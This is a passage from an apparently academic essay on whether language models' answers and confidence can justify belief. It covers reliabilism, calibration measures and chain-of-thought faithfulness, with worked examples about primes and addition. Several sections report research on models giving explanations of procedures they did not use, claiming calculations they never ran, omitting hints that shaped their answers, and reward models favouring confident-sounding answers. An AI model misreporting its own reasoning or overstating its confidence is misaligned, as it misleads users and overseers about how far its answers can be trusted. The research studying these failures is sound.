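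(its probability at temperature 1)^(1/T).

A model that says "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time at temperature 1 will say "yes" about 55% of the time at temperature 2 and about 98% of the time at temperature 0.1. Temperature doesn't affect what the model has learned, so these figures can't all be its credence. Keeling and Street suggest using temperature 1, the usual setting in training, and letting the program pick any word, however unlikely. Even then, they say, we lack an account of why the spread of answers should match a credence. Reading the probability of "yes" directly avoids random sampling, but it still gives the probability of a word rather than a credence in a claim.

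These doubts matter most for the view that conviction can justify a belief. Foley's account requires confidence that would survive reflection, and Huemer's requires that something seem true to the believer. A model can be trained to write "95%" without having that confidence or having anything seem true to it.

### The model as an instrument

Even if the model believes nothing, a user who accepts its answer has a belief, and we can ask whether that belief is justified. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, answer a similar question about computer simulations, such as those scientists use to study epidemics. Simulations go through far more steps than anyone could check. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process essentially epistemically opaque if people, given their nature, can't know everything in it that bears on its results. If justification required checking every step,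 nobody would be justified in believing a simulation's results.

Durán and Formanek reply with computational reliabilism, which keeps the form of Goldman's process reliabilism but replaces the mental process with a computer. A person's belief about a simulation's results is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

They describe four sources of reliability. The first is verification and validation. Verification checks that a program correctly carries out the mathematics behind it, and validation compares its results with measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which looks for results that very different models share. The third is the past record of similar methods, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself.

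Like Goldman, Durán and Formanek think that a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody has shown that it is reliable. But they add that a researcher who trusts a way of checking simulations must be able to give reasons for trusting it. One of their examples is a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, which starts from a random arrangement of households. If the program that generates the random numbers is faulty, nobody should trust the results, however good the rest of the simulation is. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reliable processes ends.

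A language model fits the account less well than a simulation does. Engineers can verify a program for trial division by comparing it with the mathematics. But nobody wrote down how a language model should recognise primes, so they have nothing to compare the model with. They can still validate the model by checking its answers against a table of primes. Robustness analysis is weaker evidence than it looks because it works only if the models differ enough. If five language models agree that 91 is prime, they may all have learned the same false rule from the same websites.

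Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the account to machine learning and argues that accuracy isn't enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a program on about 1,850 ID photos to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which Durán takes to mean that it was right about 95% of the time. Strictly, the score is the chance that the program ranks a random criminal's photo above a random non-criminal's, and its share of correct answers could be lower. When Wu and Zhang retrained the program on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original program had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán denies that this justifies believing that a particular person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the program has no connection with what researchers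 know about either.

His conclusion is right, but it fits awkwardly with his definition of a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. A program that was right about 95% of all faces would meet that definition, whether or not it was consistent with any theory of crime. A reliabilist can object more simply that success on one collection of photos doesn't establish success elsewhere, and Durán himself doubts that the program would do as well on a larger and more varied set. Also, if one passer-by in a hundred were a criminal, a program that correctly classified 95% of criminals and 95% of non-criminals would still be wrong about 84% of the people it called criminals.

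Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program for diagnosing cancer patients and recommending treatments, succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' best diagnoses.

On the instrument view, the model's "95%" is another reading, and tests have to show whether it correlates with accuracy. The user's confidence in the model also needs a basis. A user who grows surer of a model just by using it, without ever checking an answer, is in the same position as Roxanne with her fuel gauge.

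### Reliable transmission without reflection

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) treats a model as more than an instrument but less than a full knower. He uses Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which comes from reliable processes, and reflective knowledge, which also requires a justification of the methods. Hila thinks language models have something like animal knowledge, because they reliably pass on information that people have already established, which approximates what reliabilists mean by justification. But they have no access to the reasons that information is well founded and can't evaluate evidence themselves, so their answers can be no better than the text they learned from.

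Hila worries that users who accept a correct answer without understanding it have beliefs that are less justified than they could be. If enough people do this, he expects society to become worse at producing the reflective knowledge that the models depend on.

A language model can probably be better than the text it learned from if developers also train it on checkable answers. Even if most of the text recommends the last-digit rule, this training can favour division, because division gets more answers right.

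Hila's claim about reflection is harder to answer. A model can give a good explanation of why trial division works, but so can a textbook. Hila would also require the model to have access to the basis of its own answer. Experiments can test whether the model's explanations describe that basis.

### If there is no believer

If models have no beliefs, reliabilism is the theory least affected. Researchers can count true sentences as easily as true beliefs, so they can still measure how reliable a model's method is and ask whether its training tends to produce good methods. Any belief that a reliable method justifies will then be the user's, and the user's process also includes deciding which answers to accept. Someone who checks surprising answers may have a more reliable process than someone who believes everything the same model writes.

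The view that conviction can justify a belief would apply only to users. If a fluent answer makes it seem to a user that 91 is prime, then by Huemer's principle that user has some justification for believing it until they find a defeater. Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard this as dangerous. They use "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation, so that people feel they know something without having judged it.

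Likewise, only users and developers could have excuses. A user could be entitled to rely on memory and basic reasoning while reading an answer. But they aren't entitled to rely on the answer in the same way, because people can check a model's answers about primes without using the model.

### Which process counts

Whether or not the model has beliefs, reliabilists face the generality problem of how broadly to describe a process. A single answer is either right or wrong, so only a kind of process can be right 80% of the time, and the process behind any answer belongs to many kinds. When a learner looks at 91 and says "prime", her process can be described as applying the last-digit rule, judging a number at a glance, or calling a number prime because it ends in 1. In 1998 Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued that reliabilists cannot say whether a belief is justified until someone specifies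 which kind matters, and that reliabilists had found no principled way to choose.

For numbers up to 100, the last-digit rule's accuracy is 81% if we count all its verdicts, 57.5% if we count only its "prime" verdicts, and 50% if we count only those for numbers ending in 1. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, so from 901 to 1000 only 14 of its 40 "prime" verdicts are right, or 35%. A reliabilist who set the standard at 75% could call the learner's belief about 91 justified or unjustified just by changing the description. (Trial division avoids this problem, but few methods are that reliable.)

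Mark Heller proposed in 1995 that context determines which procedure is judged. A teacher setting a test on numbers between 901 and 1000 will care about the 35%, while someone marking a quiz on small numbers will care about the 81%. People already rely on context in this way when they use words such as "tall", and Heller's answer is the most useful one for anyone deciding whether to rely on a method. Its drawback is that two people can disagree about whether the same belief is justified and both be right.

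Erik Olsson and Martin Jönsson appeal to how people ordinarily describe one another's thinking. People tend to agree on descriptions that are neither very general nor very specific, just as they say "dog" more readily than "animal" or "dachshund". People would say that the learner "went by the last digit", and reliabilists can use that description.

Others look for the kind of process in the believer's psychology. William Alston argued that each belief results from a particular function that turns certain features of a situation into a belief. Jack Lyons developed a similar idea in 2019, in which the relevant kind is the algorithm the person's mind runs, together with the settings that affect it. Here the algorithm is the last-digit rule. Identifying the process this way excludes loose descriptions like "judging at a glance", but it gives no reason to prefer 57.5% or 35%, because the algorithm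 is the same for small and large numbers.

James Beebe tried to remove that remaining choice with statistics. He starts with all the cases in which the same kind of system solves the same problem by the same procedure. He then narrows them down to the broadest group that can't be divided further in a way that affects how often the answers are true. But we can nearly always divide further. Of the 40 numbers up to 100 that the last-digit rule calls prime, 14 are divisible by 3, and the rule is right about only one of those (3 itself). It is right about 22 of the other 26. Separating out the multiples of 7 isolates more errors, and if we go on, we end up with groups in which the rule is always right or always wrong. Julien Dutant and Olsson objected that Beebe's proposal, if it gives a definite result at all, makes reliability the same thing as truth.

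Juan Comesaña suggested in 2006 that the relevant kind of process is always believing a particular claim on the basis of particular evidence. He pointed out that reliabilists aren't the only ones who need to be able to tell what a belief is based on. Anyone who says that Mike Ditka has good reasons for his prediction, but that he doesn't believe it for those reasons, needs this too. In arithmetic, though, the proposal needs adjusting. Believing that 97 is prime on the basis that it ends in 7 can never lead to a false belief, since 97 is necessarily prime. We would have to consider similar claims about other numbers, and so would again have to choose which ones to include.

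### What these solutions select for a model

When a language model outputs "91 is prime", the process that produced the answer could be described as answering questions in general, answering questions about mathematics, or answering this question in this wording at this temperature. A developer might report that a model answers 90% of a set of mathematics questions correctly, but the model could still be using a bad rule for primes if few of the questions were about primes.

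Heller's solution applies easily to language models. A user should look at the model's record on the sort of question they are going to ask, an approach that Durán's point about local reliability also supports. The appeal to ordinary descriptions works less well. People have long practice in saying that someone saw, remembered or guessed something, but no comparable practice in describing how a model produced its answer. They say "the AI told me" whether the model did a sum, gave legal advice or invented a quotation.

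The solutions of Lyons and Comesaña require facts about the model itself. Researchers can vary the question to find out what an answer depends on. If a model classifies 21, 51, 81 and 91 as prime but not 22 or 95, its answers probably depend on the last digit. Researchers may also find that several processes contribute to the same answer, so the model has no single algorithm. Asking the model how it reached its answer would be much quicker, but this works only if its explanation describes the procedure it used.

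### Whether the reported procedure is the one used

Sosa pointed out that a believer can be mistaken about which process produced his belief. One example is the learner who says "prime" because 97 ends in 7 but sincerely cites her divisions. A reliabilist will judge her answer by the last-digit rule, because that rule produced it. If she also knows the rule is bad, her case is awkward for Goldman's account of blameless belief. She is using a method she believes to be unreliable, but she doesn't know she is using it, so she seems as blameless as someone who has never heard anything against the rule.

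Anthropic's researchers found a similar mismatch when they traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the exact last digit, and together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, working from right to left and carrying the 1, which it hadn't used.

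Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but developed its own procedure for adding "in its head" during training because the text didn't show it how. The researchers' method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and some of what it reveals may come from the tools rather than the model. In this case, however, the estimate and the last digit account for the answer well, and neither appears in the model's explanation.

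In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found another unfamiliar procedure in three mid-sized models. These models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add two numbers by combining positions on the helix, somewhat as one adds hours on a clock face.

If a model describes a procedure it didn't use, the error is harmless as long as the real procedure is as good as the one described. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) suggests that it sometimes isn't. Models write a sum from left to right, but carries move from right to left, so a model has to anticipate them. According to this study, models look only one digit ahead. In 446 + 257, the hundreds digit depends on whether the tens carry. The tens digits, 4 and 5, add up to 9, so they carry only if the units do. The units do carry (6 + 7 = 13) and the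 answer is 703, but a procedure that looks ahead only to the tens can't determine whether the hundreds digit is 6 or 7.

If such a procedure defaults to no carry when the carry is uncertain, it will get the hundreds digit right in 95.5% of additions of random three-digit numbers, but in only 55% of those where the tens digits add up to 9. The school method is always right if done without slips. So a user who judged the answer by the procedure in the model's explanation would trust it too much and would not know which sums to check.

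### Reasoning that the model writes before it answers

In the addition experiment, the model explained its answer after giving it. Many models now write out their reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text can affect the answer because the model reads it while writing the answer. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) divides tests of such reasoning into external methods, which use only what the model reads and writes, and internal methods, which inspect the computation.

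Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used an external method on 7,691 correct answers with written steps from Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there, producing 21,238 continuations. The altered step led to a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics problems, 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions, and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The model was also least accurate on the harder tasks to begin with. Jia and Mu conclude that written steps are mostly decoration when a task is easy for the model and affect the answer more when it is hard.

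The model may instead have noticed the error in the easy problems and corrected it. A pupil who finds a wrong number in her working may go back to the question, recalculate and get the right answer, which would be a sign that she is using her method well. By Jia and Mu's main labels, the model explicitly corrected the error in only 1.6% of the school mathematics cases and silently ignored it in 94.5%. But another language model assigned those labels, and how it divided cases between ignoring and correcting changed greatly with the wording of its instructions. Whether the error reached the final answer is much more certain, since two people who labelled 500 cases agreed on this every time. Jia and Mu also make clear that they tested whether the written steps constrain the answer, not whether they describe what happens inside the model.

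Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested whether two small models use the reasoning steps they write down. They gave the models lists of facts about invented words and asked questions that required following a chain of two to six facts, with each step written out. Then they changed one fact and ran the model again. They copied the model's internal activity at the words stating the changed step into the same place in the original run. If the model was using that step, its final answer should change to the one the altered fact implied.

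In the larger model, Qwen3-4B, this happened for 76.9% of the steps, compared with 11.3% when the researchers pasted the activity in at a random place. Pasting in the activity for the altered fact in the prompt changed the answer in 83% of cases, which is about the most the method could be expected to detect. So the content of most written steps did influence the answer. Editing the written step, as external tests do, changed the answer in 88.2% of cases and so overstated how often the steps influenced the answer. In the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, only 54.8% of steps passed the internal test, and the figure fell from 68% for chains of two facts to 30% for chains of six.

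The study tested two small models from the same family on an artificial task. The facts were invented, so neither model could have remembered the answers from training, which may have made the written steps matter more than they do for familiar questions. The study still shows that a model's written reasoning can be part of how it reaches an answer, so the addition example doesn't generalise to everything a model writes about its own procedure. But it doesn't follow that a model used every step it wrote.

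Reading more of what the model writes may not settle the matter. Jia and Mu cite earlier work in which models trained to reason, when a hint had influenced their answers, mentioned it less than 20% of the time. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that the computation that produces the explanation may never use the information about the hint, or may use it without naming it. These two cases look the same from outside. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether developers can train models to describe their internal mechanisms correctly, and whether a model can describe its own mechanisms better than another model can. Success would supply part of what Hila says is missing. But developers would need an independent way to check the descriptions, or they might only be training the model to give more convincing ones.

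### Confidence in a procedure that the model did not follow

If a model says that it used trial division but its answer came from the last digit, then confidence in trial division gives no support to the answer. This is so even if the confidence is fully deserved. A user who can't tell whether the model followed the procedure has to allow for both possibilities. Suppose it really divides 80% of the time and goes by the last digit otherwise, whatever the number. For a number chosen at random from 1 to 100, the probability that a "prime" verdict is right is

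(0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 23) / (0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 40) = 24.6/28, or about 88%.

Only better evidence that the model divided would raise this figure. More confidence in division can't raise it, because the calculation already assumes that division never fails.

A good record is still evidence of reliability when the reported procedure is false. If a model has got 95% of thousands of varied three-digit sums right, a user has good reason to trust it on similar sums, however it works them out. The procedure matters when the user goes beyond the tested cases. The school method works for numbers of any length, so a person who has mastered it on three digits can be trusted with ten if they are careful. A procedure that looks only one digit ahead has more chances to fail as the numbers get longer.

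The steps a model writes can also justify a user's belief even if the model did not follow them. If the model writes that 97 leaves a remainder when divided by 2, 3, 5 and 7, the user can check each division and conclude that 97 is prime. The user's belief then rests on the divisions, wherever the model's answer came from. But a bare report that a calculation took place gives the user nothing to check. When Anthropic's researchers asked a Claude model for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but they found no evidence inside the model that it had.

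## Whether a language model's confidence tracks its accuracy

Someone who asks a language model whether 91 is prime usually can't see how it reached its answer, but can see that it wrote "95% sure". Even if that figure doesn't justify the answer, it could be evidence that the answer is right, as a thermometer's reading is evidence about the temperature. By Bayes' theorem, the user should multiply their prior odds that the answer is right by how often the model gives that figure when it is right, divided by how often it gives that figure when it is wrong.

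Suppose a model writes "95%" beside 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The ratio of these rates is 4, so a user who started at even odds should now be 80% sure, not 95%, that an answer marked "95%" is right. If the model writes "95%" beside the same share of right and wrong answers, the ratio is 1, and the figure shouldn't change the user's confidence in the answer.

### Calibration and discrimination

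Researchers mostly use three measures. For expected calibration error, they sort answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The Brier score is the average of

(confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect score is 0. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 if every right answer outranks every wrong one and 0.5 if confidence doesn't separate them at all. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to get the higher confidence.

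The last-digit learner calls 40 of the numbers from 1 to 100 prime, and 23 of them are prime. If she is 95% confident each time, her calibration error is 95 − 57.5 = 37.5 points. Her Brier score is (23 × 0.05² + 17 × 0.95²) / 40, or 0.385. Her AUROC is 0.5 because she is equally confident in her right and wrong answers, which makes every comparison between them a tie.

Now suppose she lowers her confidence to 57.5% on every verdict. The calibration error disappears and the Brier score falls to 0.244, but she makes the same 17 mistakes and still can't tell which verdicts are wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, likewise note that a model whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy has zero calibration error but no discrimination. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside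 the other two measures.

To discriminate, she needs some information about individual numbers. Adding up a number's digits would show her whether it is in the group of 14 multiples of 3, where one of her verdicts is right, or the group of 26 other numbers, where 22 are right. If she keeps the last-digit rule but sets her confidence at 7% for the multiples of 3 and 85% for the others, all three measures are good.

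| Confidence in "prime" verdicts | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for all | 37.5 points | 0.385 | 0.50 |
| 57.5% for all | 0 | 0.244 | 0.50 |
| 7% for multiples of 3, 85% for the rest | about 0 | 0.108 | 0.86 |

The Brier score improves by about 0.14 at each step. The first improvement comes entirely from calibration. The second comes from resolution, which is how much the share of right answers varies between confidence levels. Only the second helps a user choose among her verdicts, because a user who accepts those with confidence above 80% will get 22 right out of 26.

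A constant 57.5% is still of some use to someone who has never met the learner, since it indicates how far to rely on her in general. But that person needs a reason to think the figure fits the questions she is answering. For numbers from 901 to 1000, only 35% of her "prime" verdicts are right, so the confidence that was perfectly calibrated on small numbers is 22.5 points too high there.

### Hedged answers and flat ones

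A rule that is wrong in 17 cases out of 40 gives poor support to the learner's flat answer, "91 is prime". "I'm 57.5% sure that 91 is prime" is a weaker claim. If she lowered her confidence because she had counted her mistakes, she may well be justified in that level of confidence, and both an internalist and a reliabilist can say so. But she has gained no better reason to accept that 91 is prime. A user could sensibly take a small bet on the hedged answer but shouldn't use it in a proof.

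DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that calibration doesn't prevent models from misleading people, because a model may be uncertain internally and still state every answer without qualification. In his example, a model answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence in each and gets exactly 35 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But if each answer reads "The answer is X", users who believe them all will be wrong 30% of the time. DeVilling wants models to state an answer outright only when their confidence is above 90% and to add qualifications below that.

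He is right about confidence that users never see, but researchers can also test the wording shown to users by counting how often answers that begin "It's definitely" or "I think" are right. Hedges need this test as much as numbers do. A model that wrote "I'm not certain" before every answer would avoid overclaiming, but its hedges would be no more useful for identifying mistakes than the learner's constant 57.5%.

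### Early results and current models

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that models could sometimes judge whether their own answers were true. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared the model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the model gave to its answers matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterward. The same year, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that when such assistants are asked to state their confidence as a number, that number can match their accuracy better than the probabilities they assign to their words.

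Later research has often found those figures too high. Wang and colleagues gave a set of mathematics questions to three small reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and sampled ten answers to each question. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a confidence below 50%, and confidence clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that we should expect a model's stated confidence to fail to track its accuracy, because the model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right when they do. This explains how the failure could happen, but it doesn't show that it must. A model's text about rivers is often accurate, and its text about its own chances of being right could be too, but only measurement can settle whether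 it is.

Measurements of the most capable models are harder to compare. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. It describes calibration as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. Declining to answer is a useful way to express doubt, but counting refusals can't show discrimination unless we also know whether the model would have got those questions wrong.

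### Two studies with opposite results

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions. Each model gave its answer and confidence in a single response. AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, so a right answer nearly always had higher confidence than a wrong one.

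These figures are based on only nine errors by DeepSeek and eight by Sonnet, after the researchers dropped one disputed question about the origin of French fries. With nine errors, moving one wrong answer from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower AUROC by about 0.11.

Marking errors can also make a model look overconfident, because a confident right answer may be marked wrong. The researchers read every answer that had been automatically marked wrong and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. In one case, the answer key listed the tennis player Jimmy Connors as having won ten Grand Slam titles, when he had won eight. The researchers did not check the answers marked right, so they would have missed any that were wrong.

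Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, found that four small models tended to report more confidence in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The models came from the OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral families, and their stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36, where 0.5 is chance. They were most confident in plausible inventions, such as an account of a syndrome whose name the researchers had made up.

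The two studies differ in at least three ways that could matter. Meyer and colleagues tested more capable models. Their models gave a confidence figure together with the answer, whereas Mason and Anand asked about confidence separately. Most importantly, the trivia questions had answers, but half of the 200 prompts in Mason and Anand's main test did not, because they asked about people who don't exist, imaginary diseases, future events and invented citations. A model that can't recall who won a boxing match may have some sign that its memory is weak, but a prompt that assumes an imaginary disease exists can lead the model to continue as if it were real. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed.

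There are also reasons to be cautious about the lower figures. Mason and Anand don't say which questions or confidence scale they used to get them. For the other signals they tested, they describe measuring how well each one separates answerable prompts from unanswerable ones, not right responses from wrong ones. The models received 800 prompts between them and responded properly to 75.8%. Even if they got all 400 answerable prompts right, they must have responded properly to at least 206 of the 400 unanswerable ones, for instance by saying that a treaty they were asked about doesn't exist. If Mason and Anand scored stated confidence the same way, a model that was rightly sure the treaty didn't exist would have counted as overconfident.

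Mason and Anand also offer a proof that text alone can't reveal whether a model is being honest. Suppose a user asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model should report the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. A model whose response depends only on the question will respond the same way in both cases, so it can't reliably be honest in both. The proof is valid, but it allows the model only two honest options, answering and declining. A model could instead say that it is 50% sure the study exists, and over many such questions that figure could be well calibrated. The proof also doesn't predict that confidence will be highest when the model invents an answer.

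A user who asks a capable model ordinary trivia questions therefore has some reason to take its confidence seriously, but this reason doesn't extend to questions about things that may not exist. Meyer and colleagues also had DeepSeek write five claims about each of 20 people and give its confidence in each claim. Among the 88 claims they could check against Wikipedia, the average confidence was 92% for the true ones and 83% for the false ones. AUROC was 0.884, but only five claims were false, and the model had given one of those at least 90% confidence.

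### How the request changes the figure

If a model's stated confidence reflects a stable estimate, different ways of asking for it should give similar results. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. In the third, a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0.

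Before the experiment, the researchers set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for treating the numbers, the labels and the choice to answer or pass as measures of the same thing. The highest correlation was 0.25, between the labels and the choice, and the correlation between the numbers and the choice was slightly below zero. About 87% of the numerical responses were 90 or higher, and the model passed in 27% of those cases when it had the choice. Under the scoring rule, answering gives a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so a model whose actual estimate was 90% should never pass.

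The larger models that Meyer and colleagues tested were steadier, but their confidence still changed with the wording of the question. The researchers kept each answer fixed and asked the model about it again, in different words or by asking for the chance that it was wrong. The confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average. If a user had accepted only answers with confidence above 80%, the change of wording alone would have reversed the decision on 4% to 9% of answers. A user who relies on a published AUROC should therefore ask for confidence the way the researchers did.

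Ghosh and colleagues also trained probes to predict, from a model's internal activity before it answered, whether its repeated answers to a question would disagree. On factual questions, the probes succeeded using activity from very early in the computation. But in 9 of 11 combinations of model and question set, a program that looked only at the words of the question did at least as well as these early probes. Some of what looks like a model's awareness of its own limits may be recognition that certain kinds of question are hard. That recognition is still useful for deciding which answers to check, as long as the same kinds of question stay hard.

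### When repeated answers agree

A user can ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, instead of asking how confident it is. Ghosh and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 842 questions and compared agreement with stated confidence. The models got about 28% of the questions right. Agreement had a higher calibration error than stated confidence, about 7 points versus 4, but twice the resolution. Stated confidence had the lower error because it stayed near the average success rate, as the learner at 57.5% did.

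Meyer and colleagues found that agreement was the weaker guide, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. Part of the difference may be that they drew only three extra answers, so agreement could take just four values and many right and wrong answers tied. Their models also gave more informative figures.

More seriously, a model can repeat its mistakes. All three extra samples agreed with four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight. If DeepSeek's samples had been independent, each with about a 9% chance of being wrong, all three would have been wrong less than once in a thousand times. In these cases, a user who treated the four matching answers as independent evidence would have become more confident in a wrong answer.

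The last-digit learner is an extreme case. If asked ten times whether 91 is prime, she will wrongly say yes every time. Repeating a question, like rechecking a rule by using it, can catch a slip but not a flaw in the rule. It also makes answers from a faulty rule look better supported than they are.

### How people respond to confident answers

Confidence that tracks accuracy helps users only if they respond to it, and people usually read words rather than percentages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and express certainty or doubt in each answer. They then measured how often answers with strong expressions, such as "I am 100% sure", were wrong. Comparing those rates with each model's overall error rate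 gives a rough idea of how well strong wording predicts a correct answer.

| Model and language | Wrong overall | Wrong when strongly worded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 19% | 11% |
| GPT-4o, Japanese | 23% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 41% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Japanese | 69% | 70% |

In English, strong wording from GPT-4o multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 1.9. From the smaller Llama model it multiplies them by about 1.1, and in Japanese it does nothing. A user who accepted every strongly worded English answer would be right 89% of the time with the first model and 62% with the second. The wording may be identical, so the user needs to know the model's record. (These models date from 2024, and newer ones may use such expressions better or worse.)

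To measure reliance, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of English and French, English and German, and English and Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question, such as the capital of Kiribati, and only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", then chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on strongly worded replies about 65% of the time on average. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely even more on plain statements with no expression of confidence, which supports DeVilling's worry about flat answers.

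The researchers multiplied each reliance rate by the matching error rate to estimate how often a person would accept a strongly worded answer that was wrong. The estimates are 7% in English and 12% in Japanese for GPT-4o, and 25% and 55% for the smaller Llama model. Nobody observed people making these mistakes. The two rates come from different sets of questions, and multiplying them assumes that people are as likely to trust a wrong answer as a right one. That was true in the experiment, where participants never saw the answers, but outside it people can sometimes recognise a wrong answer.

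The comparison between languages doesn't depend on that assumption. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions were weak, than in English, where about 4% were. The extra hedging may not protect Japanese speakers, because the same bilingual people relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English. Perhaps this is because hedges are so common in ordinary Japanese conversation that they signal less doubt. A developer who matched a model's hedges to its accuracy in one language would still have to find out how readers of another language interpret them.

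## What happens when training raises confidence directly

Experimenters have used training to make people and language models more or less confident, then checked whether their accuracy changed. The results depend on what the training rewarded, which was often something other than accuracy.

### Teaching people to spot liars

A leading American police manual tells interrogators that liars look away, cover their mouths and shift their posture unnaturally. Research has not found any of these behaviours to be a reliable sign of lying. *I'm Innocent!* (Kassin and Fong, 1999) tested whether learning such cues helps people judge suspects.

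Sixteen people played the suspects. Each committed a mock crime, such as shoplifting or breaking into a computer, or did something similar but innocent, and all had an incentive to deny the crime under interrogation. Forty students, half of whom had taken a course in the cues, then watched recordings of the denials. The trained students were less accurate than the untrained ones, but they were more confident and gave more reasons for their judgments.

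With only 20 students in each group, the fall in accuracy may be partly due to this particular course or these suspects. A meta-analysis of 11 studies of lie-detection training found a small average gain in accuracy of about 4%. But Kassin (2008), in *Confession Evidence*, concluded that police officers with special training are no better than laypeople at telling whether a suspect is lying. When researchers gave police investigators a similar task, training and experience seemed to make people more likely to judge suspects guilty, but no better at picking out the guilty ones.

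The extra reasons are awkward for internalists, who can usually tell a good thinker from a merely confident one by asking for reasons. Here the course gave students bad reasons along with the confidence. Because the course looked expert, the students had some justification for trusting it, so an internalist could say their judgments were partly justified. A reliabilist would say they weren't, and a court would have no reason to give a judgment more weight because the observer had taken the course.

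### Regular surroundings and prompt feedback

Training can also produce real skill. Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein studied experts who decide well under pressure. They expected to disagree about intuition, but in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that predict what will happen, and the person must have had a proper chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They added that a person's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether their judgment is accurate.

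An environment can be regular and still uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but the better move wins more often, so players can learn it through practice.

The cues in the manual are weak, and an interrogator may never learn whether a suspect was lying. The feedback can also be misleading. An officer who wrongly decides that a suspect is guilty may press for a confession, and Kassin and Cleary (2025) review cases in which innocent people confessed to police and went to prison. Such a confession looks to the officer like proof that the first judgment was right, but the judgment helped produce its own confirmation, as in the case of Roxanne and her fuel gauge.

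These two conditions make Goldman's idea of meta-reliability more specific, since practice that meets both tends to produce reliable methods. Primes are perfectly regular, so what a learner picks up depends on the feedback. For language models, the feedback is the reward developers use in training.

### Rewarding what people approve of

Developers who train a language model on human preferences usually use a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these scores depend on how confident an answer sounds. The researchers made two copies of the same answer and added a random confidence rating of 7 to 10 out of 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the confident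 copy higher, even when people had rejected the answer. Quality can't explain the difference, because the copies were otherwise identical.

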